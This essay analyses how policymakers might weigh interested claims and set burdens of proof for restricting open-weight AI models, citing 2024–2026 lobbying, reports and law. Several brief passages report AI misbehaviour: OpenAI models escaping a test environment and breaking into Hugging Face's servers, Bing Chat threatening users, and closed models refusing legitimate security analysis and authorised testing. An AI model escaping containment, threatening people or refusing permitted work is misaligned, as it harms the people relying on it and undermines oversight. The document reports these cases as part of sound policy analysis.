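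Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, has a financial interest in both closed and open models. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer told investors that its chips run every model and that it gains share as people adopt both kinds. She also said that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, so it would lose if open models ruined them. But open models are particularly attractive to a chip seller. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) explains that Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, whereas many buyers who run open models have no such alternative. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could in time become its main customers.

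Microsoft and Google rent out access to models through their cloud services, and Google develops open models as well as closed ones. Hugging Face needs people to keep sharing models. Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want cheap ones, and the president of Replit, one such start-up, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Chinese developers gain customers abroad who might otherwise never try their models. A director at Z.ai said in 2025 that it was necessary to be open "for people to use our models", as Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

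Evaluators and commentators have interests too. Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3, also tests closed models for developers such as Meta and presumably wants to keep their business. CAISI belongs to a government that has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. Brookings, a think tank, defended open weights in *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). A note beneath the article mentions "a diverse array of funders" but names none. Policymakers would have almost no sources left if they excluded everyone with a stake.

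### From DeepSeek to the open letter

OpenAI had suggested action against Chinese models well before the summer of 2026. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, sent proposals to the White House in March 2025 that called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and warned that the Chinese government could make it manipulate its models to cause harm. He suggested that security requirements for data centres in friendly countries could include a ban on Chinese equipment and "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether he meant all Chinese models or only those with these faults. He also wrote that the world needs both open and closed models.

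Lehane's privacy argument confused DeepSeek's app with its downloadable weights. Chinese law may oblige DeepSeek to hand over what people type into the app, but a company that runs the weights on its own computers need not send DeepSeek anything. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that both OpenAI and Meta, which published open models at the time, were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known.

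The dispute intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, which means training it on the output of another model, in this case Anthropic's Fable. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then raised the possibility of imposing sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to a company, as Stout (2026) recounts in *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

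On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restricting open models. The later copy hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. Some organisations whose evidence policymakers may want to use also signed, including Amazon, Mozilla, Reflection AI and Nathan Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI.

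### Anthropic's three proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are seldom legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

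- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
- deter distillation on an industrial scale
- require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

All three could also help Anthropic. The first two would slow its Chinese competitors and make its own models harder to copy. The third would apply to Anthropic too, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya observed in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Amodei spoke well of proposals to exempt less capable models, which would spare most small teams from testing. Mishcon de Reya thought this was the right structure, provided AI companies don't set the threshold alone.

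Compulsory testing could also block some releases, if a government forbade publication of any model that failed. Amodei's denial concerns a ban on open models as a category, so it is consistent with supporting such a rule. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he said in August he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

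### Documented positions and anonymous reports

People have made much stronger claims about what the companies asked for in private. The table shows who stands behind each claim.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI suggested banning some Chinese models from data centres | OpenAI, in a public document |
| Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models | Amodei, by name |
| The leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition" | David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, by name |
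| Leading labs or their allies propose a ban every three to five months | One unnamed source |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals | The New York Times, citing unnamed officials |
| The US government's review of new models leaves out open ones | Several unnamed people |
| Nvidia's campaign helped bring that about | One academic's inference |

The report of repeated lobbying comes from Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Its source, whom Axios describes as close to the administration, named no company. Uren repeated the report four days later without adding a second source. The report could be true without contradicting Amodei, because OpenAI, an investor or some other ally might have done the lobbying.

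The New York Times spoke to more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They said that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had organised a counter-campaign. The Times report deserves more weight than the single source in Axios, even though the newspaper is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright and some of its sources may work for competitors. The report does not show that Amodei lied, since a company can seek restrictions on Chinese firms without seeking a ban on open models.

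Lobbying records are too vague to show whether a company sought restrictions on Chinese models. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists export controls and national security among the topics Anthropic disclosed for early 2026. Those topics would cover a request to restrict Chinese models or a request to restrict chip sales, a restriction Anthropic openly supports. Headlines can also mislead. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says that progress in Chinese open models is "not an argument against openness".

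Supporters of openness lobbied too, and the government's next decision suited them. In early August the White House showed companies a voluntary framework under which officials would review advanced models for 30 days before release. The White House did not publish the text, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote that the exclusion "seems to have stemmed in part" from a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agreed with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thought the campaign had gone too far if it had exempted them from safety reviews.

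Some circumstantial evidence supports his explanation. Nvidia employees took part in meetings about the framework, and Huang had met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But the framework depends on developers co-operating voluntarily, and a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. So officials might have left those models out even without a campaign, although that would not explain why they left out American open models.

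### How far a claim should change a belief

A speaker's interest matters because it affects how likely the speaker is to make a claim when it is false. Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 20% chance that a new open model will cause a certain serious harm. A developer that keeps its own weights closed then warns that it will. Suppose also that the developer would be 95% likely to give this warning if it were true and 80% likely to give it if it were false, because such warnings help its business.

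Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would cause the harm and 800 would not. The developer would warn about 190 of the 200 and 640 of the 800. Only 190 of its 830 warnings, or about 23%, would be correct. The general formula is

new belief = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the belief beforehand, t is the chance of hearing the warning if it is true and f is the chance of hearing it if it is false. With the developer's figures this is 0.19 ÷ 0.83, so the warning should move the policymaker only from 20% to 23%.

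If an independent tester warns with probability t = 0.80 when the harm is real and f = 0.10 when it is not, it would warn about 160 of the 200 harmful models and 80 of the 800 harmless ones. A warning should then raise the policymaker's belief that the harm is real to about 67%. The tester misses more real dangers than the developer does, 40 against 10, but its warnings are far more informative because it seldom gives false ones. The strength of a warning as evidence depends on t divided by f, which is 8 for the tester and about 1.2 for the developer.

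The developer's warning still slightly raises the policymaker's belief that the model is harmful. A self-interested warning would suggest that the danger is invented, as some critics believe, only if the developer were more likely to warn about harmless models than harmful ones.

The absence of a warning from the same developer would be much more informative. The developer would give no warning for 10 of the harmful models and 160 of the harmless ones, so the policymaker's belief that the model is harmful should fall from 20% to about 6%. A closed developer who concedes that a rival's open model adds little danger is therefore worth listening to, and so is an open developer who admits that its own release adds a lot.

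Additional speakers add little evidence when their judgments are not independent. If ten developers with these incentives each reached a separate judgment and all warned, belief would rise to about 58%. If all ten signed the same statement after reading the same report, their warning would be only slightly stronger evidence than a warning from one. Likewise, 250 signatures on a letter in favour of openness add little to the first.

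These probabilities are all invented, and the result is most sensitive to f. If the developer would give a false warning with probability 0.40 instead of 0.80, its warning would raise belief to 37%. A policymaker can learn something about f by checking whether the developer has ever described an open model as safe. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so Anthropic does not warn about all of them.

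### Checks on an interested source

A company can make its claim more credible by doing something that it would find difficult or costly if the claim were false.

- It can publish its methods and data. A company that exaggerates then risks someone repeating the test and exposing it.
- A body with different interests can replicate the result. Two closed developers who confirm each other's warnings do not meet this standard, and neither do two signatories of the open letter who praise each other's models.
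- It can say things that go against its interest. Dean Ball, a policy strategist at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, although his employer had warned about distillation. Stout reports that he also called open models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in leading models. The first remark deserves more weight, because the second suits OpenAI. Lambert's nervousness in October about GLM-5.3 counts for more because he builds open models.
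- It can make predictions with dates.
- It can apply the same test to its own products, with their safeguards both on and off.

A statement against interest deserves weight only in proportion to what the speaker stands to lose by making it. OpenAI may have gained from signing the open letter, even though it sells closed models. It also publishes open ones, and Forlini suggests that it wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies may offer. Signing also spared it the criticism that Anthropic received.

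### A warning from Anthropic

In his July post, Amodei disputed the letter's claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". His main worry was biology, where sufficiently capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defending against it took years.

Anyone can confirm some of his warning without trusting Anthropic. Developers cannot withdraw published weights or monitor how people use them, and the letter's signatories concede that weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

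The claim about biology is harder to check. Amodei points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. The programme is fair evidence that defence is slow, but it does not show that a model can speed up an attack. The largest laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, though it was too small to rule one out and Amodei was writing about more capable models. He did not say how capable a model would have to be or when he expected one, so no result so far could prove him wrong.

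Amodei did better on the other checks. He opposed a ban that he said would protect American AI companies from competition. This probably went against his interests, though not by much, since people were already accusing Anthropic of wanting a ban. He also asked for the same tests for closed models as for open ones, and wrote that testing should settle who benefits more. A policymaker could reasonably accept the point about recall and support testing, but treat the claim about biology as a hypothesis. Amodei's word alone should change a policymaker's belief in that claim about as little as in the 23% example.

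### A reassurance from the open letter

The signatories argue that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Huang was less cautious when he shared the letter, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". According to the letter, defenders need models as good as the attackers', and many people can find and fix weaknesses in a model that anyone can examine.

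The letter contains no data on any of this and makes no dated prediction. Its main support is an analogy with open-source software. The analogy is imperfect because fixing a flaw in a program makes everyone who installs the new version safer, whereas an attacker can keep using an old model after its developer improves the refusals in a new one. The signatures of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which protect companies against hackers, carry more weight on security than that of the food delivery company DoorDash, but they come with no evidence either.

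The best evidence for the letter's view is an incident that month in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. It then used the open model GLM-5.2, which worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's account, quoted by Uren.

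Hugging Face gains from openness, and Brookings and Uren repeating its account of closed models refusing requests does not independently confirm it. But the account is specific, and outsiders can test it by giving closed models similar attack records and seeing whether they refuse. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that uses both open and closed models, says that commercial providers also regularly refuse authorised security testing. The firm has much less to gain from openness, so its experience makes Hugging Face's account easier to believe.

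The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open model. It doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers, because it doesn't measure what attackers gain. The advantage of open models for defenders might also shrink if closed developers relaxed their restrictions for verified defenders, a change Mishcon de Reya favours.

The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", which is a modest statement against interest. But they held harms to a stricter standard of evidence than benefits, since they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and did not demonstrate the security benefits they claimed. A policymaker could accept that open models help defenders and still have no reason to believe that releasing a particular model's weights makes the public safer overall.

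### Whether it is a fallacy to look at motives

Companies and their supporters sometimes object that questioning motives is a fallacy, because a claim is true or false no matter who makes it. They are right about data that other people can check. For example, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported what GLM-5.3 could do, and anyone with enough computing power could download the model and test it. Where independent testers have found the same thing, Anthropic's motive for reporting it no longer matters.

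Considering a company's motives is reasonable, rather than a fallacy, when people have to take its word. Suppose Anthropic reported, from private records, that hackers whose accounts it had closed were moving to open models. Outsiders could not see the records, so they would have to consider whether Anthropic would say this even if it were false. A judge likewise considers a witness's motives when the witness stands to inherit from the accused.

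In July 2026, people on both sides of the dispute argued from motives. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the Times that it was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry", mostly about money and market power. Stout argued that a ban would give a few American firms "a legally protected moat". Both may well be right about who would profit, but that doesn't show whether Kimi K3 is useful to hackers.

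A company's motives can matter even when every figure it publishes is accurate, because it chooses which figures to publish. Suppose a developer compares two equally dangerous models on ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one test shows a difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer publishes only that test, genuine data will appear to support the false conclusion that one model is more dangerous. Policymakers should therefore ask for a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned.

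## Deciding how much proof a restriction needs

Even after discounting every source with a stake in the outcome, a policymaker will often end up with an estimate like "perhaps one chance in ten that this release does serious harm". That may be plenty of evidence for one kind of restriction and far too little for another, depending on how much of the harm the restriction would prevent and how bad it would be to restrict a safe release or allow a harmful one.

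### Two ways to be wrong

A government can restrict a release that would have done no harm or allow one that does a great deal of harm, and these two mistakes hurt different people.

When a government restricts a harmless model, the developer loses customers, but much of the loss falls on people who would have used the model. A hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company does without a model, and a start-up pays more for a closed model or never launches. Few of these would-be users know what they have missed, and companies that sell closed models benefit.

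When a government allows the release of a harmful model, the victims are people like the owners of a small firm hacked by a ransomware gang, or a woman whose classmates make fake images of her. They had no say in the release, may live in another country, and have little prospect of compensation from a developer who cannot see who used the model.

Officials have more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from blocking a useful one, which pushes them towards too much restriction. A disaster involving a model they approved could end their careers, but nobody will blame them for a medical tool that was never built. Lobbying can push them either way, because companies on both sides of the dispute can organise. The victims of a future attack cannot, because they do not yet know who they are.

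The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so it should reflect how bad each mistake would be. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A juror who took his ratio literally would convict only when at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure. In most civil cases, a wrong verdict is about equally bad for either side, and anything over 50% is enough. Neither threshold is automatically right for open weights.

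### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a release causes a given harm, H the size of that harm, e the remedy effectiveness (the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent), and C the losses from the restriction, including the benefits people would miss out on. H should count only the harm the release adds to the baseline.

Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × H. With it, the expected loss is p × H × (1 − e) + C, because some of the harm still gets through and society pays the cost whether or not the model was dangerous. Restricting is the better choice when

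p × H × e > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (H × e)

Suppose a release might cause $50 billion of harm, and a restriction would cost $1 billion and prevent 20% of that harm. A policymaker should restrict the release if they think the probability of harm is above a threshold of 1 ÷ (50 × 0.2), or 10%. The table shows how the threshold changes with the restriction's effectiveness.

| Share of the harm prevented | Probability of harm needed to justify the restriction |
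|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 2% | 100% |
| 1% | No probability is high enough |

At 2% effectiveness, the restriction would do no better than break even, even if the harm were certain. Debates about open weights are mostly about how likely the harm is, but overestimating a restriction's effectiveness tenfold is as serious a mistake as overestimating that likelihood tenfold.

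A restriction that is 20% effective would prevent $10 billion of harm from a dangerous model at a cost of $1 billion, so wrongly allowing that model costs a net $9 billion. Wrongly restricting a harmless model costs $1 billion. Because the first mistake is nine times as costly, a one-in-ten chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the restriction.

The formula is easiest to abuse when the imagined harm is very large. If H is $10 trillion instead of $50 billion, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.05% from one ten times smaller. Someone could justify almost any restriction by describing a bad enough disaster, or any release by imagining the cures it might lead to. A very large H or C therefore needs to rest on a claim specific enough to test.

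The formula also treats a dollar of loss the same no matter who bears it. A government may reasonably give extra weight to deaths, to victims who had no choice, or to a disaster from which the country could not recover. It should state how much, so that others can check whether it applies the same weight to the next case.

### What a delay is worth

The formula assumes that a government decides once, with the evidence it has. Usually the government can also delay a release while it gathers more evidence. It can lift the delay later, but nobody can recall published weights, so only a delay keeps both choices open.

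Suppose the probability of harm is 5%. With the figures above, the threshold is 10%, so a permanent restriction is not worth its cost. Now suppose the government could instead delay the release for three months, at a cost of $100 million, while an independent tester examines the model. The tester would flag 80% of harmful models and 10% of harmless ones, and the government would restrict only a flagged model.

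- There is a 4% chance that the model is harmful and the tester flags it. Restricting it then saves $9 billion, which is worth $360 million on average.
- There is a 9.5% chance that the model is harmless and the tester flags it anyway. Restricting it then wastes $1 billion, or $95 million on average.
- The delay itself costs $100 million.

The expected gain is 360 − 95 − 100 = $165 million. With this tester, a delay is worthwhile if the probability of harm exceeds about 2.7%, compared with 10% for a permanent restriction.

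The whole gain comes from the testing, so if nobody learns anything in those three months, the government has spent $100 million for nothing. Delays also tend to last, because extending one is less risky for an official than ending it. If the government keeps renewing a delay, it has in effect imposed a ban without having to meet the standard for one. Waiting also loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

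The same reasoning is a weaker argument for delaying a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it if trouble appears. The case for testing before release can therefore be stronger for an open model, even if both models are equally likely to cause harm.

### The case for openness by default

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, makes a good case for placing the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not deal with it. Evidence for a restriction would have to meet "a minimum threshold of confidence".

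Many organizations besides the model's developer can stop harm from open model weights. Banks can block fraudulent payments, software companies can fix flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check what customers order. A policymaker who looks only at the model's safeguards will overestimate how much preventing harm depends on them.

Rules written for all developers tend to be hardest on open ones. A company that controls access to its model can comply with a licensing rule or limit its liability by watching its customers, but an open developer cannot. If the best open models disappeared, businesses and public bodies would have to rent their AI from a few firms.

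According to the commentary, risk depends on confidence in an estimate as well as on probability and harm. The formula above has no term for confidence, so a 10% estimate from a large trial and a 10% guess produce the same expected loss. A policymaker who had to make a permanent decision should treat them alike. But a guess is more likely to change with new evidence, so waiting for that evidence is more valuable. Low confidence is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban and a fairly good argument for a short delay with testing.

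Some of the commentary's evidence is out of date. In August 2025 it could say that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Since then, Epoch AI has used an open model to build working attacks on current versions of Firefox. The commentary also compares AI with groceries, electricity and the web, which it says people would not let a government restrict without compelling evidence of harm. But governments inspect food and wiring before anyone has been hurt.

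It accepts something similar for AI. If necessary, it says, governments could require developers of leading models to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and document why they decided to publish.

### The case for earlier action

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow the release of an advanced model's weights only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They also warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety.

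The outcome of a case can depend entirely on whether critics or the developer must bear the burden of proof. The largest laboratory trial with novices could neither show that AI helped them nor rule out that it doubled their success rate. That result would permit the release of a similar model if critics bear the burden, but block it if the developer does. The developer's burden may be impossible to meet if applied strictly, because ruling out a small effect can take thousands of participants.

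In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make a stronger argument for acting early. They argue that waiting for evidence can prevent it from ever appearing, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers in documents that a court might later read.

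The available evidence is also biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record had helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings. The uneventful weeks after the release of GLM-5.3 could lead people to neglect warnings in the same way.

Casper and colleagues also recall how cigarette companies used demands for more proof, and they question the motives behind some current demands. One such demand appears in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani, who also helped write the six-step checklist for marginal risk. The article asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, five of its authors, including a vice-president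 at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the standard is no less reasonable because of who proposed it.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a model, for example by forbidding its release, while process rules limit how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register the model, assess its risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues concede that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because such rules collect the missing information about risks.

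They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute that studies AI. They answer the objection that reporting rules would lead to harsher ones by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that harsher rules were necessary.

That is a good answer, but they dismiss the burden on open developers too quickly. They say that mistakenly requiring extra paperwork does negligible harm, which is plausible for registration but less so for an independent risk assessment that a university team has to pay for. They would also require developers to monitor how people use a model after release. An open developer has no logs of that use, so requiring the same report from open and closed developers would effectively ban open release without anyone having to prove that a ban was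 justified.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report recommends no particular policy.

The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes restrictions without confident evidence but would accept outside testing. Casper and colleagues want testing now and accept that outright restrictions may have to wait. The two sides still disagree about what to do when a test result is alarming but uncertain.

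Governments can settle part of that disagreement in advance by deciding what they will do if certain evidence appears. A city on a river does this when it sets the water level at which it will evacuate a district. People who disagree about whether the river will ever rise that far can still agree on the level. For open weights, a government might commit to delaying the release of any model that can carry out a named set of attacks beyond the ability of existing open models. Someone who thinks such a model is ten years away could agree to this because they wouldn't expect it to delay any releases before then.

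An advance commitment also makes it harder for a developer to ask for a bigger trial after seeing an unwelcome result, or for a critic to replace a failed prediction with a vaguer one. But it works only if the test measures something close to the harm, and AI tests go out of date quickly.

### NTIA's answer in 2024

The US government's most thorough answer to this question is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. After reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set beforehand, and act if the added risks came to substantially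 outweigh the added benefits.

Letting releases continue while the evidence is inconclusive is less neutral than it sounds, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want a restriction. NTIA said as much when it wrote that limits on access to models "should require significant evidence of risk". It also argued that banning releases would make it harder to learn about them.

An appendix shows how advance thresholds might work for weapons. It uses a grid in which one axis is who could build a weapon with a model's help, from a specialist with a doctorate to an average person, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. If a model helps only people with doctorates and the supplier tracks purchases, the government does nothing. If it helps someone with a master's degree and the materials come from a specialist supplier with no legal restrictions, the government considers restricting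 either the models or the materials. If it helps an average person but the materials are already heavily regulated, the only remaining option is to restrict the models. Restrictions on models apply to closed models as well as open ones.

The grid is only an illustration, and it leaves out each measure's cost and chance of working. But it makes officials compare a limit on weights with a limit on materials, which could also stop people who never use AI.

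NTIA admitted that its plan had a serious weakness, because the evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model. It proposed watching closed models, since the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it gives governments a "policymaking runway" in which to test the closed model and decide what to do about open ones. A gap of somewhere between three and ten months leaves enough time for capability tests and perhaps one laboratory trial, provided the government starts at once. But in 2024 NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

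### The export rule and the EU exemption

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule on advanced chips and AI models. The rule controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models but not published weights, since American export law does not generally cover technology that anyone can already obtain.

The exemption also helped some closed models. According to The National Law Review, the rule left out any model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one. If an open developer published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, closed models below that level would have been exempt too. This made sense for a rule meant to keep abilities from foreign rivals, who could download the open model anyway, but each large open release would have loosened the rule without anyone checking whether the release was safe.

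On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, as Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The final rule to formally replace it did not reach the White House for review until February 2026, according to the blog post *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The withdrawal is not evidence of how dangerous open weights are, because the rule had not restricted them.

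The European Union's AI Act goes further than either American document because it places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and exempts open models from only some of them. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of other developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that makes large businesses sign a separate agreement, as Kimi K3's does, probably would not qualify for the exemption.

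The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model, though downloaded weights cannot be recalled. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code accompanying the Act emphasises precautions before release because open models are hard to monitor.

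The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger. The AI Frontiers commentary objects that open developers who cross a computation threshold may suddenly face duties they have no clear way to meet. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where a mistake mainly results in some unnecessary paperwork. Most of the EU's duties are process rules, so a rough threshold is tolerable there, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

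### The American position in late 2026

By the summer of 2026 the US government was restricting closed models more heavily than open ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. A restriction can affect far more people than it is aimed at. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

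The White House's voluntary review covers American closed models with state-of-the-art hacking skills and exempts open models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Xinhua's sources said open models might be reviewed later if their abilities jumped. In August, Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) reported no mention of open weights among 15 technologies the White House considered critical to national security.

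Judged by the value of waiting, reviewing closed models but exempting open ones is close to backwards. The government can review a closed model after its release and still have it switched off, as it showed in June, whereas reviewing an open model is most useful before release. If open models are added only after their abilities jump, the review could come one release too late. Closed models are usually more capable and give early warning of what open ones will do, which is a reason to test them first but does not explain exempting open models.

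### How courts and trade law handle uncertain harm

Courts in other areas of law have had to decide what governments may do about harms that have not happened yet. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), cable companies challenged a law that made them carry local television stations, which Congress feared would otherwise fail. Justice Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law would directly and materially relieve them. These two requirements correspond roughly to p and e in the formula.

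The Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence, then narrowly upheld the law in 1997 on a much larger record. It said that Congress need not wait to act until the whole harm has occurred. A government can meet the test with a reasonable prediction supported by substantial evidence, so people who quote only the 1994 phrase make the test sound stricter than it is.

The test protects speech, and it is an open question whether model weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads weights to learn what a developer thinks, so they seem more like a machine. But publishing them lets researchers study and discuss a model, and a model's main product is text. Even if courts decide that weights are speech, the government may meet the test more easily when it cites national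 security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of a Chinese-owned app, largely because China might use it to collect Americans' data. The justices did not require proof that China had already done so.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires countries to base restrictions on science. Where the science is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional measure using the information available, but it must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

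Japan lost two WTO cases that show how the limits work. It had required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit, and in 1999 the appeal judges found that it had not done enough to gather the missing evidence or review the rule. In 2003 they rejected its restrictions on American apples, which it said might carry fire blight, a plant disease. Japan could not call the evidence insufficient, because scientists had studied the disease for about two centuries and found little sign that apples spread it.

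The agreement does not cover AI models, but its conditions would suit a delay on releasing open weights. They let a government act on incomplete evidence but require it to seek the evidence that is missing. The apple case also counters the argument that any remaining doubt justifies precaution, because doubt that remains after thorough study is different from ignorance about a subject nobody has studied.

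*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) deals with a government that gives a false reason for its decision. The commerce secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Records showed that he had decided to add the question much earlier, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could reasonably support his decision, but rejected his explanation as contrived.

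So a court may reject a restriction despite strong evidence if the agency's stated reason isn't its real one. Suppose an agency limited open weights because of biological weapons, but its emails showed that it wanted to protect American AI companies' sales. A court could send the decision back to the agency even if the biological risk were real. However, judges seldom look behind an official explanation, and they tolerate mixed motives. The ruling also concerned an agency, and Congress has much more freedom. Policymakers can apply the principle themselves by asking whether officials wanted the restriction before they first cited the danger.

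### A scale of proof

The threshold rises in proportion to a measure's cost, so a single standard of proof for every kind of regulation would be a mistake. The table applies the formula to five measures with invented costs, using the same $50 billion harm and 20% effectiveness as before. The last column lists suggested evidence to ask for.

| Measure | Cost | Threshold | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
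| Reporting | $5 million | 0.05% | A plausible route from the model to serious harm |
| Testing before release | $50 million | 0.5% | Signs that models of this ability can help with a step on that route |
| Delay | $200 million | 2% | A test, repeated by someone without a stake, in which the model clearly beats existing open ones at that step |
| Limits on hosting | $1 billion | 10% | Uplift trials or traced incidents that show added harm |
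| Ban on release | $5 billion | 50% | Several independent kinds of evidence of large added harm, and reasons why narrower measures would fail |

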